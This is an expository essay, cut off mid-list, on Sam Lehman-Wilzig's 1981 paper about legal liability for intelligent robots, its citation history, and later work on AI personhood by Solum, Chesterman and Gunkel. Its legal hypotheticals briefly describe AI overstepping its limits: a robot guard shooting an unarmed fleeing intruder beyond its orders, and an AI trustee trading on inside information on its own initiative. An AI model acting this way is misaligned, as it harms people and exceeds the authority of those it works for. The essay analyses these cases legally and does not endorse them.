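# The Influence of Sam Lehman-Wilzig's "Frankenstein Unbound" on Robot Law and AI Personhood

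## What the 1981 paper argued

*Frankenstein Unbound* (1981), by the Israeli political scientist Sam N. Lehman-Wilzig, is about how the law should deal with an intelligent machine that does harm. Lehman-Wilzig used existing legal categories, some of them ancient, rather than drafting a new code for robots. He asked which could cover a "humanoid", his word for an artificially intelligent robot with powers approaching those of a human. The categories range from a defective product, to a dangerous animal, a slave or a child, to a being that answers for itself in court.

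Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, traces the article to a paper that Lehman-Wilzig presented in 1979 at an international symposium called "The Humanities in a Computerized World". He revised and expanded it for the December 1981 issue of *Futures*, a journal of futures studies (the study of possible long-term developments in society and technology). The article did not focus on one country's cases and statutes or on a dispute that a court might soon have to decide, as a law review's editors would probably have wanted. Lehman-Wilzig acknowledged this, calling his work "preliminary discussion" and "jurisprudential speculation", and noted that the Anglo-Saxon legal tradition is generally averse to such speculation. Few lawyers were writing about robots at the time. Goding and Tranter (2023), in *The Robot and Human Futures*, describe robot law as an extremely "minor jurisprudence"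 throughout the twentieth century.

### The legal terms

A legal person is any entity, human or not, that the law treats as able to hold its own rights or duties. A company is a legal person, so it can own a building, sign a lease and owe damages. Harris mentions American precedents for the personhood of corporations and ships dating back at least to the nineteenth century, although lawyers still dispute how to read some of them. A robot is not a legal person. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), an AI system is currently property, with no rights or duties, and so incurs no direct liability. Someone injured by a machine can get compensation only from a legal person responsible for it.

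An injury can lead to civil or criminal proceedings. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured party can claim compensation. Most torts depend on fault, usually carelessness, but under strict liability the defendant pays without proof of fault. The state prosecutes crimes, and most serious crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. In his discussion of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, Kingston (2018) asks separately whether criminal liability could ever apply and how civil law would classify a program.

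Lehman-Wilzig moved freely between criminal law and the law of compensation. His abstract emphasizes "humanoid" criminality, but several of his categories come from the law of compensation, where the machine's mental state matters much less. A manufacturer can owe damages for a machine that has no mind, but a court cannot convict the machine itself of murder without first deciding that it has one.

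### The machines he had in mind

The first half of the article deals mostly with the threats that powerful AI might pose to humanity. It includes a list of what machines could do, which McNally and Inayatullah, two planners working for Hawaii's courts, quoted at length in 1988 in *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century*. According to the list, machines can imitate any other machine, show curiosity, react to the sight of themselves and recognise others of their kind. They can also learn from their mistakes, be as "creative" and "purposive" as people, reproduce in five different ways, and live indefinitely by repairing themselves.

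Lehman-Wilzig introduced all of these as things that researchers had "already created or proven", but creating something is very different from proving it possible. For curiosity and recognition, he cited the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter, who had built small wheeled robots. But what Walter called self-recognition was only a robot responding to the reflection of its own lamp in a mirror. The claim about imitating any other machine is a mathematical result about general-purpose computers. Self-reproduction comes from the mathematician John von Neumann's theoretical work on automata. In the fifth of von Neumann's modes, the "probabilistic" one, random changes would let complex machines evolve from simple ones, much as mutation does in biology, but no one had a machine that did this in 1981.

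The article then suggests that such machines count as alive. It relies on the mathematician John Kemeny, who listed six marks of living things: metabolism, locomotion, reproducibility, individuality, intelligence and a "natural" composition. By Lehman-Wilzig's account, Kemeny found that AI mechanisms have all six. The last is hard to accept, since a manufactured robot is artificial in any ordinary sense. Lehman-Wilzig also cites a critic, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence such an "organism" could in principle reach, but did not expect it in the "visible future".

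The legal half of the paper rests on a much weaker claim than this. A machine that learns, and so does things its maker did not foresee, causes problems for product liability law whether or not anyone would call it alive. Lehman-Wilzig sorted the harmful behaviour of such machines into four categories, with examples from cybernetic research and science fiction, and then asked who would be legally responsible for it.

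### The legal categories, from product to person

According to Harris, the second half covers a range of legal statuses, from the robot as property to the robot as "fully legally responsible" for itself. Lehman-Wilzig expected robots to move along this range. He compared the humanoid with the slave, who over time acquired a more "human" legal character, and thought the same could happen to machines as their moral, aesthetic, creative and logical powers grew.

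McNally and Inayatullah's example of a robot guard that shoots an intruder helps distinguish the categories. They use it only for product liability, but it applies to the other categories too. Suppose the intruder was unarmed and running away, so that a human guard would clearly have been wrong to fire.

**Product liability** holds the makers and sellers of a product liable for harm that its defects cause. This approach treats the guard as a complex appliance, so its knowledge and intentions are irrelevant. The intruder's lawyer looks for a defect, such as a sensor that mistook a torch for a pistol, and claims from the manufacturer. The article also lists importers, wholesalers, retailers, repairers, installers, inspectors and certifiers as possible defendants, drawing on a textbook by the legal scholar S. M. Waddams.

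The parties would first have trouble agreeing on what the product was. McNally and Inayatullah ask whether the maker of the robot's arms, the software designer or the owner should pay. Kingston asks whether a program is a product or a service. If it is a service, the victim would have to prove negligence. A manufacturer may also argue that the guard was in good order when it left the factory, and that the guard or its new owner has since reprogrammed it. If the guard learned over six months of patrols to shoot at running figures, it is not obvious that it was ever defective.

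Lehman-Wilzig cited earlier writers who had applied product liability to computers. His other categories concern the legal history of animals, slaves and so on, and Harris finds no one in Lehman-Wilzig's references who had already applied that history to AI. Doing so appears to have been Lehman-Wilzig's own contribution.

The next category is **dangerous animals**. McNally and Inayatullah connect it with movement, because robots that can move about by themselves resemble animals in both the risk they pose and how intelligent they seem. Here the keeper is liable, so in our case the claim shifts from the manufacturer to the warehouse owner, who chose to keep an armed robot there and failed to control it.

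Lehman-Wilzig thought the practical difference between product liability and treating the machine like an animal was "relatively small", but the metaphysical difference was enormous because the machine would be a legal entity with "properties of consciousness". He also held that the later steps would then follow inevitably. Lehman-Wilzig (2007) explained the comparison through ancient Jewish law, which demanded much closer supervision of a goring ox than of a docile sheep. On this reading, the law credited animals with consciousness but not with volition, the ability to choose how to behave, and people knew in advance which animals were dangerous.

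The comparison with animals also fails here, because an ox has a temperament typical of its species, whereas two robot guards of the same model may behave quite differently after a year in different buildings. Classifying robots with animals probably does not commit anyone to a view about consciousness either, since a court can make a tiger's owner pay for a mauling without considering whether the tiger is conscious.

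**Slavery** combines two things that the earlier categories keep apart, since the slave was property and was also a human being who understood and chose. Deibel, a scholar of Roman law, sees the legal relationship now forming between people and machines as a return to the Roman roots of law. The old systems disagreed about who should pay, and in his 2007 account Lehman-Wilzig set out three answers:

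| Legal system | Rule for harm done by a slave | The guard's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Jewish law | The master is not liable, because the slave understands the consequences | Owes nothing |
| Roman law | The master is free of criminal liability but not of civil liability | Pays compensation |
| American slave law | As in Roman law, but with no civil liability if the slave acted in self-defence | Pays, unless the guard fired to protect itself |

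Under the Jewish rule, an injured intruder can claim only against the robot, which has no money. McNally and Inayatullah suggest handing the robot over to the injured party, who could then put it to work. Roman masters could similarly surrender a slave instead of paying.

To escape liability, owners would have to argue that the guard understood what it was doing. McNally and Inayatullah point out that an owner who wins this argument also gives the robot grounds to bring its own case. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described a similar tension in 1960, in a volume that Lehman-Wilzig cited. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that more intelligent slaves are less subservient.

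**Diminished capacity** covers adults who are legally independent but less able to initiate actions or understand their consequences. In 2007 Lehman-Wilzig followed English common law in dividing it into mental deficiency (intellectual disability, the effects of some strokes) and mental disease (insanity, hallucinations, uncontrollable urges). Such people lose only some of their rights.

The guard is now a defendant itself, with a partial excuse. Its lawyer would argue that it could not understand what a bullet does to a person, and so lacked the mens rea for murder. The owner is no longer liable merely as owner, though it would be careless to leave a gun with someone known to be incapable. McNally and Inayatullah doubt that the category suits robots, which they expect to be the most intelligent of species. They question the robot's moral judgement, and a machine could understand consequences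 very well and still judge badly.

They prefer **children**, or in their words the "whiz kid", high in brain power and low in wisdom. The law treats a child's mind as real but unfinished, and places some of the responsibility on the adults in charge. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) uses the same precedent, noting that parents may have to answer for what their children do, as employers may for their employees. In the shooting, the question is whether the guard's "parent" supervised it properly, and it is not clear who the parent is. The manufacturer made the guard and first trained it, but the owner has had it ever since. The law also sets an age at which childhood ends, and nobody has proposed one for robots.

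**Agency** is the legal relation in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal), who is bound by those acts. Lehman-Wilzig was most enthusiastic about this category and called it "already tailor-made" for the humanoid, because the common law requires little of an agent beyond the ability to do the job. In the passage that McNally and Inayatullah quote, he cited two standard works to show that an agent could be a slave, an infant or insane, that judges had used the term "human machine" for agents, and that an agent need not formally accept the task.

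The four categories before agency credit the robot with some degree of awareness or understanding, but under agency this hardly matters, so the sequence does not move steadily towards fuller minds. The principal pays. In the guard's case, that is whoever sent it on patrol, which may be a security firm rather than the building's owner. The dispute would be about the orders. A firm that told the guard to stop intruders by force would be in a weak position, while one that told it to watch and call the police would argue that the guard exceeded its authority.

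Agency law fits robots less well than "tailor-made" implies. The slave, the infant and the insane agent were all human, so these examples show that an agent may lack legal capacity but leave open whether an agent may be a thing. The rule that acceptance is unnecessary concerns the agent's *authority* to act. In American law, the full relation, with its duties of loyalty and obedience, normally requires the consent of both sides. Much of agency law also deals with contracts, which have little in common with a shooting. McNally and Inayatullah call the category useful but "ultimately problematic", and suspect that robots may need entirely new legal principles.

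Under **full responsibility**, the far end of the range, the robot has everything the law expects of a sane adult, including the capacity for mens rea, and it alone is liable for the shooting. The intruder sues the robot guard, and the state prosecutes it. But a robot with no property cannot pay damages, and it is hard to say what would punish it. McNally and Inayatullah quote the legal writer Raymond August, who wondered in 1983 whether reprogramming or dismantling a criminal robot would be enough, or whether the penalty should fall on its owner, designer, manufacturer or programmer, the people who were liable at the start of the range.

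### Culpability and rights

All of these categories concern who is responsible when a machine does harm. The article barely discusses what people might owe to the machine. Lehman-Wilzig (2007) said that it had dealt primarily with "legal culpability" and called the rights of such beings the other side of the coin.

If the intruder shoots the guard first, present law treats this as damage to property, and the owner can claim the cost of repairs. McNally and Inayatullah take their test for whether the guard has rights of its own from the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who argued in the 1970s for giving legal rights to natural objects: the thing must be able to bring a legal action itself, the court must take account of the injury to it, and the remedy must be for its benefit. The laws of dangerous animals and of agency give the guard none of these. A legislature could make the guard itself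 liable for damages without allowing it to sue anyone.

Harris found two footnotes where the article comes near the subject of moral concern for artificial entities. In one, Lehman-Wilzig asks how the law will deal with people who injure a humanoid: "Is shooting one to be considered murder?" In the other, he reports a prediction by the psychologist N. S. Sutherland that by the twenty-first century people would be debating whether robots should vote. He comments that from there it would be "but a small step to AI leadership", which sounds more like a warning than a plea for robot suffrage. Harris concludes that Lehman-Wilzig neither expressed nor encouraged such concern.

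Still, the two questions are hard to separate at the far end of the range. A court that tried the guard for murder would have to let it present a defence, and the chance to be heard is already a right.

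## Who cited the paper, and who did not

McNally and Inayatullah, the two planners at the Hawaii courts, were the article's warmest readers in its first decades. In 1988 they called it a "landmark article", and they published their own piece in the same journal, *Futures*. The word "landmark" fits *Frankenstein Unbound* well if it means that the article came early, but much less well if it means that the article influenced later writers.

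### From culpability to robot rights

McNally and Inayatullah worked in a research unit that looked for issues few decision-makers had noticed but that might later matter a great deal. They kept returning to robot rights, despite what they called "constant ridicule". They cite Lehman-Wilzig's article in 22 of their 62 notes, and in 15 of those they credit another writer, such as von Neumann or Wiener, as quoted by him. Much of their evidence that robots might count as alive is therefore second-hand, as is all their material on the law of agency. They also reproduced three long passages from the article: the list of machine powers, the account of the leap from product to dangerous animal, and the case for agency.

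Lehman-Wilzig had asked about culpability, but McNally and Inayatullah used this material to try to convince readers that robots would probably have rights within 25 to 50 years, which required premises his paper did not contain.

McNally and Inayatullah drew partly on Christopher Stone, whose test for holding a legal right they applied to robots. Stone had also observed that each extension of rights seemed "a bit unthinkable" beforehand. If so, the strangeness of robot rights is a poor reason to reject them, though it is no reason to accept them either. Stone's example of a polluted stream was more useful to their argument. When a landowner sues a polluter, the court balances the interests of those two, and they may reach a compromise in which nobody counts the damage to the stream. McNally and Inayatullah expected the same to happen with robots. Judges would weigh the interests of manufacturers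 and users against those of people whom robots had injured or put out of work, and the robot would not be a party.

They also drew on traditions that do not reserve moral standing for humans. They took from the Indian philosopher P. R. Sarkar the idea that mind is present in everything, most developed in people and least in rocks, and that technology might one day become a good enough vehicle for it. They cited Buddhist thought and Jamake Highwater's account of American Indian views, in which the collective includes trees, animals and stones. (Highwater's claim to Native American descent was false.) They also cited the legal scholar Clarence Morris on a Chinese tradition that ranks harmony with nature above written law. Morris himself wanted nature to be a party to lawsuits, with guardians to speak for it as they do for children.

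McNally and Inayatullah concluded that robots should have rights "not because they are like humans" but because of what they are in themselves. That conclusion fits badly with the list of machine powers they had borrowed from Lehman-Wilzig, which is irrelevant if likeness to humans is irrelevant. They had a partial answer in a theory of how new groups acquire rights by Neal Milner, a political scientist in Hawaii. Milner's first stage requires an image of the group as rational, and they thought robots in the West might make no progress toward rights until people saw them that way. On this reading, the list helps to persuade a Western public, whether or not it gives a good reason for robots to have rights.

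McNally and Inayatullah also disagreed with Lehman-Wilzig's view that the steps beyond treating robots as dangerous animals were inevitable. Straight after quoting that passage, they remarked that rights are "politically won and lost". They expected courts to treat robots as slaves, given how unequal the world already was, and thought robots would gain rights only if that strengthened the capitalist system, most likely during a crisis. They do not present this as a disagreement, but it is a large one, and they seem to be right. Freeing American slaves took a war and a constitutional amendment, rather than a gradual change in how judges saw their minds.

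McNally and Inayatullah are the one clear case in these years of anyone both citing Lehman-Wilzig's paper and building on its substance. Their work may also have introduced its legal categories to readers who never read the original. According to Harris, a 2001 article by a writer named Sudia on the "jurisprudence of artilects" (artificial intellects) reviewed various legal precedents and offered a blueprint for a "synthetic citizen". One of its four references was to McNally and Inayatullah. Harris does not report which precedents Sudia used, so it is possible but unproven that Lehman-Wilzig influenced the article indirectly.

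### How early it was

Others had raised the subject before Lehman-Wilzig. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1964 that the "civil rights of robots" might become a real problem sooner than anyone expected. The philosopher William Lycan lectured on the topic at Kansas State University in 1972, and that year Stone asked in a footnote whether the analysis of natural objects might also apply to computers. These were only remarks and a lecture, and Harris puts Lehman-Wilzig's article first among those that considered the legal personhood or rights of artificial entities in some depth.

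Lehman-Wilzig's nearest competitors are two American lawyers, Marshal Willick and Robert Freitas. In 1983 Willick published an article in *AI Magazine* on whether courts would extend the status of person to intelligent machines. His precedents were slaves, the dead, fetuses, children, corporations and people with intellectual disabilities. Lehman-Wilzig also draws on three of these six. Freitas published an informal piece in *Student Lawyer* in 1985. He noted that robots were property under the law at the time and predicted that disputes over liability, and later over "robot liberation", would put pressure on that rule.

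Lehman-Wilzig used older legal statuses as models for machines before either of them did. It is less clear who first argued for machine rights. Willick argued outright that "computers will be acknowledged as persons", and that once machines duplicated human abilities perfectly, still distinguishing them from people might be mere prejudice. Lehman-Wilzig had made neither claim in 1981.

There is no sign that either lawyer, Freitas or Willick, knew Lehman-Wilzig's paper. The first writer Harris found citing it on the legal future of AI was Hu, who in 1987 gave software engineers and managers brief advice about possible new computer crime laws. Freitas's article has no formal citations, so the lack of a reference to Lehman-Wilzig is weak evidence, although Freitas did mention Putnam by name. If Willick independently came up with half of the same analogies within two years, they were probably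 easy to find for anyone who asked the question, and might have entered the debate without Lehman-Wilzig.

### Passing mentions, 1985 to 2009

The computer scientist Yorick Wilks cited the article in a paper for the 1985 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, where Willick also presented a paper. Two years later the information scientist Chris Fields cited both conference papers for the suggestion that intelligent artefacts might be something other than tools, perhaps persons. Fields argued that highly intelligent computers were more than "mere" tools, though less than citizens. The article prompted three replies in the journal *Social Epistemology*, none of which attracted much notice.

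Harris thinks Lehman-Wilzig probably influenced Fields indirectly, but the evidence is weak. A status between tool and citizen resembles the middle of Lehman-Wilzig's range, but Fields did not cite him, and Wilks had written about the possible privacy of machines as early as 1975, starting from Putnam. Fields also had Willick's paper, which was more directly relevant. Wilks cited Lehman-Wilzig again in 1998, in a discussion of legal precedents relevant to computing, but did not propose there that machines be given more rights or responsibilities.

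The next citations that Harris describes come from research on how people treat robots. In 2004 Christoph Bartneck, who works on human–robot interaction, wrote about the legal futures imagined in science fiction. He mentioned Lehman-Wilzig in a single sentence, as evidence that legal studies of robots had arrived and that robots would therefore soon be part of society, which was an odd use of a paper then 23 years old. Bartneck and colleagues cited the paper similarly briefly in 2007, in work on people's hesitation to switch a robot off. The same year Dirk Spennemann listed it among many others in a section headed "What Rights Do AI Robots Have?", and in 2009 David Levy cited it when discussing the ethical treatment of conscious robots.

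By this point the article was known as an early work on robot rights. McNally and Inayatullah were the first to read it that way. It is unknown whether Bartneck, Spennemann or Levy found it through their work.

### The counts

Most of this citation trail comes from Harris's history, which grew out of an earlier systematic search for publications on the moral consideration of artificial entities. Harris checked the reference lists of the important publications and used Google Scholar to find works that cited them, choosing what to read by judgement rather than strict rules. On Google Scholar, Lehman-Wilzig's article had seven citations before 2007, or roughly one every three and a half years. By 2021 it had 78, an average of about five a year from 2007 onward.

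The obvious comparison is *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), in which Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee or claim constitutional rights. That essay had 628 citations when Harris checked. Harris also searched for authors' names in the 270 of 294 publications from the systematic search whose full text was available, excluding each author's own works from that author's count.

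| Name searched | Texts containing it, of 270 | Share | Google Scholar citations of the article, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solum | 27 | 10.0% | 628 |
| Freitas | 13 | 4.8% | not given |
| Inayatullah | 11 | 4.1% | 82 |
| Lehman-Wilzig | 7 | 2.6% | 78 |
| Willick | 4 | 1.5% | not given |

Solum is cited eight times as often as Lehman-Wilzig on Google Scholar, but only about four times as often in the 270 texts. A likely reason is that many of Solum's readers are lawyers writing on intellectual property and liability, whose work falls outside this set.

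The sample's main weakness is that Harris was studying moral concern for AI, while Lehman-Wilzig's subject was culpability. Writers on tort and criminal law, some of whom cited his paper, are mostly missing from the 270 texts. The systematic search did not find the paper itself; the earliest substantial item it found was McNally and Inayatullah's. The 2.6% figure is therefore a fair measure of how often people writing about robot rights mention Lehman-Wilzig, but very weak evidence about robot law in general.

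The name searches are also imprecise. Nobody checked the hits by hand, so a bibliography entry counts as much as three pages of discussion. A search for "Inayatullah" would match any of that author's many works on futures studies, and "solum" is also a Latin word. A search for "Lehman-Wilzig" can also miss mentions, because the online text of McNally and Inayatullah's article sometimes spells the name "Lehman-Wilzeg".

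Bar-Ilan University's undated page for Lehman-Wilzig's *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence* (1981) shows a newer figure of 58 citations on Scopus. Scopus covers a selected set of journals and books, while Google Scholar includes theses, preprints and much else, so the drop from 78 to 58 does not mean that interest has fallen.

### Solum's silence

Harris reports that Solum did not cite the earlier writers Lehman-Wilzig, Willick, Freitas, Fields, or McNally and Inayatullah, and Solum's 179 footnotes confirm this. Solum cited other sources even where his article overlaps with Lehman-Wilzig's, which would have been a natural one to cite on product liability for faulty expert systems, ships that courts could find "guilty", infants and the insane, slavery, and what could count as punishing a program.

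Solum wrote in a footnote that, "so far as I know", Stone was the first legal thinker to raise these questions, in his own footnote of 1972. Lehman-Wilzig would not have displaced Stone, since he wrote nine years later and was a political scientist. But somebody who knew of a whole article on the legal definition of AI would probably have mentioned it there. The simplest explanation is that Solum had never come across the article, in which case the similarities between the two works do not reflect influence.

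Harris suggests that the earlier writers were easy for a law professor to miss because none of them held a post in a law school or published in a mainstream law review. This is plausible, but Solum read well outside the law, citing *Byte*, *Scientific American*, three science fiction novels and the second *Terminator* film. Solum also cited a 1991 article from *AI Magazine*, where Willick had published. Still, a current issue of a magazine is easier to notice than one from eight years earlier, and an article in *Futures* was harder still to notice. Solum thanked a law librarian and a law student for research help, but the tools of a law library in 1992 were unlikely to turn up a journal of futures studies.

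The practising lawyer Curtis Karnow also did not cite Lehman-Wilzig when he proposed "electronic personalities" as a new legal entity in 1994, nor did he cite Solum or even Stone. The futurists who were most vocal in predicting machine intelligence, including Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, did not cite Lehman-Wilzig either. Harris finds that people throughout this literature kept starting from scratch, apparently unaware of one another.

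It is a separate question why later writers cited Solum so much more. Harris considers several explanations, and the other early authors allow a rough test of them:

- **Legal credentials** cannot be the whole story. Willick was an attorney, and few people cited the article.
- **Timing** does not work well either. Karnow wrote two years after Solum, yet Solum has about three times as many citations as Karnow's articles on personhood and liability put together.
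- **Wording** explains little, as Harris concedes. "A legal definition of artificial intelligence" is close to Solum's own title, and less fanciful than "rights of robots".

The remaining explanations for Solum's lead are the law review itself and the quality of the work, and there are too few cases to separate them. Students edit most American law reviews, including the one that published Solum, although Harris calls such journals peer-reviewed. Publication there therefore gave the essay visibility among lawyers more than expert vetting. Solum had 57 pages to Lehman-Wilzig's 16 and spent many of them answering objections one at a time, which gives later writers more to argue with. The lead then probably grew because people cited what others were already citing. More than half of Solum's citations date from 2018 to 2021, when many people suddenly wanted a legal starting point.

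"Landmark" is too strong a word for the paper's influence up to 2009. One article built on the paper at length, and a handful of others mentioned it. Harris's own phrase, "limited direct influence", is about right for those years.

### The author returns to the subject

Lehman-Wilzig returned to the topic after his 1981 article, although Harris understandably believed that he had written nothing else on it. On 10 December 2006, he lectured in Melbourne Beach, Florida, at a colloquium on the law of "transbeman persons". The Terasem Movement, which organised the colloquium, published the text in a Terasem journal in 2007. Its founder, Martine Rothblatt, uses "transbeman" for a being that claims human rights and obligations but may fall outside accepted ideas of legal personhood. Examples are a mind running on a computer and a person revived from cold storage. Lehman-Wilzig (2007) recalled the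 article he had written exactly 25 years before, copies of which were available to the audience, and discussed the other side of its question, the rights of such beings.

Lehman-Wilzig reused most of the old categories as stages on the way to rights. He sensibly dropped product liability, since a product has no rights. He also moved the Rubicon one step later, from the shift between product and animal to the point where a machine acquires volition and the law can no longer treat it as a kind of animal. Consciousness remained the basic ground for having any rights.

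The other categories changed their meaning in the same way. "Frankenstein Unbound" had used slavery to illustrate who pays for the harm a slave does, while the lecture used it to show that the law can treat a being as property and still recognise that it thinks for itself. Adults with diminished capacity are still protected from being killed or maimed, so a machine might count as fully "human" without having equal rights. Lehman-Wilzig also pointed out that medieval Europe treated children as small adults who could work and face punishment, and that their lives improved as the law took that independence away. He concluded that anyone who cared about artificial beings should be wary of demanding equality for them too soon.

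He also separated agents from servants, refining the category he had liked best in 1981. A butler dresses his employer as the employer wishes, while an airline pilot takes passengers to another city without asking them how to fly. Lehman-Wilzig expected AI to become less like the butler and more like the pilot. The distinction is useful for liability as well as rights, because employers are harder to blame for how work is done when they have less control over it.

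At the end of the lecture, Lehman-Wilzig (2007) warned that if rights are graded by intelligence or self-awareness, a being that surpasses humans can claim more rights than they have, or argue that humans deserve fewer. This is a serious difficulty for his own scheme, in which legal status had always risen with ability, and he left it unsolved. On policy, he preferred what he saw as the Jewish and Anglo-Saxon habit of letting custom settle before writing it into law. He thought people should first get used to living with such beings, because legislation from above would probably provoke a backlash.

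There is no good reason to connect the lecture with the growth of interest in the 1981 article, although Harris dates that growth to 2007, the year the lecture's text came out. Bartneck had cited the article in 2004, before the lecture. Freitas's piece was also largely ignored for two decades and then began to be cited in the second half of the 2000s, though its author had done nothing similar to revive it. By then, more people were writing about the moral treatment of robots and looking for predecessors.

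## Legal personhood and robot rights after 1981

Solum's 1992 essay, which does not cite Lehman-Wilzig, takes quite a different approach. It works through the arguments on both sides of two imagined legal disputes, one about an AI trustee and the other about an AI that claims constitutional rights.

### The AI trustee

A trustee holds property and manages it for someone else's benefit. Solum imagined AI taking over this job in three stages. At first, a program invests the money and pays the beneficiaries while a human trustee supervises. The program then proves to be the better investor, and people who set up trusts start instructing the human to follow its advice. Finally, someone names the program as trustee instead of a human, to save the fee or prevent embezzlement. American law already lets companies and governments be trustees, though they act through human beings.

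One objection to AI trustees is that an AI cannot take responsibility. A careless trustee must repay the loss, and an AI owns nothing. Solum replied that it could carry insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human. But insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can jail a program. If the purpose of punishment is deterrence, Solum thought this hardly mattered, because a program built to run trusts would be incapable of stealing. He conceded in a footnote that a sufficiently intelligent AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, such as by trading on inside information from other AIs, which considerably weakens his argument about deterrence. If punishment is about what the offender deserves, he found the question harder, though he noted that the law punishes corporations without settling whether they can deserve it.

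The other main objection is that following a program is not the same as exercising judgement. Solum borrowed an example from a standard legal text, in which a trust requires investment in Imperial Russian bonds and then a revolution makes them worthless. A program might keep buying them because the price had fallen. A trustee must also be fair both to the person who receives the income now and to the person who will later inherit the capital, and must know when to settle a lawsuit. A trust could leave such decisions to a human, but Solum found no legal category of limited trustee. Anyone who may run a simple trust may also run the most complex one, so he concluded that at least some AIs would need general competence before the law let any of them serve.

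In 1992 Lawrence Solum thought that an AI able to cope with complex new situations was "not on the immediate horizon". Today's language models can easily explain what is wrong with buying the bonds of a government that has fallen, so the objection that an AI lacks the judgement to serve as a trustee has lost much of its force. The objection that an AI could not be held responsible for breaching its duties is about as strong as it was then.

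### The AI that claims rights

In the second case, an AI argues that the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States, forbids anyone to own it. Some rights for AIs would be easy to justify by their benefits to humans. For instance, free speech for AIs might give people more useful information. Solum set such justifications aside and asked whether an AI could deserve rights for its own sake.

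He first considered the view that only humans can have such rights. Corporations have some constitutional rights, but he did not think this helped the case for AI rights much, since a corporation may just stand in for its shareholders. He compared denying AIs rights out of human self-interest to the attitude of slave owners. He admitted he had no answer for someone who believes morality covers only dealings between humans.

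A second group of objections is that an AI would lack something essential, such as a soul, consciousness, feelings, interests, free will or "intentionality" (the capacity of thoughts and words to be about things). Solum ruled out arguments about souls, and about which kind of life is good, because courts in a society with many religions and philosophies should not base decisions on one of them. He thought experience should settle the other objections. The owner's lawyer would say that the AI only acts as if it were aware, and the AI's lawyer would answer that nobody can directly observe another person's awareness either. Jurors who dealt every day with AIs that seemed conscious would probably side with the AI. But Solum accepted that acting conscious is not proof of consciousness, and that a well-supported scientific theory of consciousness could show that a convincing AI had only the outward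 signs of it.

This is more persuasive as a prediction about juries than as a test of whether a machine is conscious, because a system trained on human writing can talk fluently about an inner life whether or not it has one.

The last objection to AI personhood is that people make AIs and so should own them. Solum pointed out that parents make children too, but do not own them. If scientists built a human being from raw chemicals, that person would not be their slave, so being artificial is not enough to make something property.

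### Roles, statuses and reasons

For each case, Solum asked what the AI would need to fill a particular position. A trustee needs competence, and whether it has an inner life is "simply not a useful question", but an AI that claims rights for its own sake needs much more. Lehman-Wilzig had started from existing legal statuses instead, and came closest to Solum's method when he discussed agency.

Solum's method avoids having to adopt a historical status as a whole. Roman slave law, for example, has rules about who pays for damage, but it also rests on a view of what a slave is, and someone may want the rules without the view. Under Solum's method, an AI could be a trustee without being able to vote or refuse work. He also stressed that legal rights do not imply moral rights, or the reverse. Lehman-Wilzig's approach works better where abilities are partial, because the law of children and of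 diminished capacity already deals with people who can do some things and not others, whereas Solum's trustee has to qualify fully or not at all.

Solum's two cases also illustrate a distinction that Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, draws between instrumental and inherent reasons for making something a legal person. Instrumental reasons concern what the status would achieve, such as giving victims someone to sue, and they are the main reasons companies have it. Inherent reasons concern what the entity is and what it deserves. Humans are legal persons for this kind of reason, simply because they are human. Chesterman thinks that many arguments for AI personhood start with instrumental reasons and slip into inherent ones, often because the writer is picturing a robot that looks like a person. The two kinds of reason need separate evidence,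 because a need for someone to sue has no bearing on whether a machine can suffer.

### Gunkel's four positions

The philosopher David Gunkel made a different separation in his book *Robot Rights* (2018). "Can robots have rights?" asks what robots are or could become, while "should robots have rights?" asks how people ought to treat them. He took the distinction from David Hume, who complained in 1740 that moralists slide from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. Since each question can have a yes or a no, there are four positions, which Gunkel (2019), in *The Other Question*, sets out with an objection to each:

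| Can they? | Should they? | Argument | Gunkel's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Robots are tools, and only humans have rights | Studies show that people do not treat social robots as mere tools |
| Yes, now or later | Yes | Robots that acquire the relevant capacities will deserve rights | It puts off the decision and derives "ought" from "is" |
| Yes | No | People could build robots that qualify, but should not | It demands abstinence from robot companions, or creates a new class of slaves |
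| No | Yes | People respond to social robots rather as they do to animals, and the law should reflect this | It makes morality depend on feelings, and protects robots for the sake of humans |

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson holds the third position. She argues that even if AI could be built to meet today's standards for moral consideration, that would not make building it necessary or desirable. The robot ethicist Kate Darling is Gunkel's example of the fourth. She wrote in 2012 that robots were nowhere near as complex as animals, but that people already treated some robots differently from toasters.

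Gunkel's objection to the second position is weaker than he suggests. The claim that a robot able to suffer should have rights relies on a further premise, that suffering matters morally. Once that premise is stated, the argument no longer derives an "ought" from an "is" alone. His complaint about delay is fairer, because there is no agreed test for when the waiting should end.

Most ethical theories first ask what a thing is and then work out how to treat it. Gunkel's own alternative reverses this order. He follows the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that encountering another being places a demand on us before we have worked out what that being is. On this "relational" view, a robot's moral status depends on how it appears to people and how they decide to respond, rather than on its internal properties. This avoids having to prove that a machine is conscious, but it seems open to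 the charge of capriciousness that Gunkel brings against Darling. People respond warmly to a robot with large eyes and hardly at all to software in a data centre, and the view gives no obvious reason to think either response mistaken. It also gives judges little guidance. Leonardo's *Review of Robot Rights* similarly finds that the book says too little about the legal questions that robots raise as commercial products.

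Gunkel (2020), in *2020*, a short essay on robot rights, is more practical, pointing out that robot rights need not be human rights. A home assistant might have a right to privacy, to protect a family's data, without having the right to vote. Gunkel also uses the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's division of rights into claims, powers, privileges and immunities, which a legislature could grant separately. This usefully corrects any scheme that gives robots a complete legal status all at once, including Lehman-Wilzig's. Gunkel says he cannot answer whether robots should have rights at all.

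It is unconfirmed whether *Robot Rights* cites "Frankenstein Unbound." Neither the 2019 slides nor the 2020 essay mentions it, so there is no good reason to count the book as an example of the paper's influence.

### Were the later steps inevitable?

Lehman-Wilzig was much more confident about where the law was heading. His claim that the later steps were inevitable once the law treated AI like a dangerous animal seems to need four premises:

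1. The law could make the keeper of an AI liable in the same way as the keeper of a dangerous animal.
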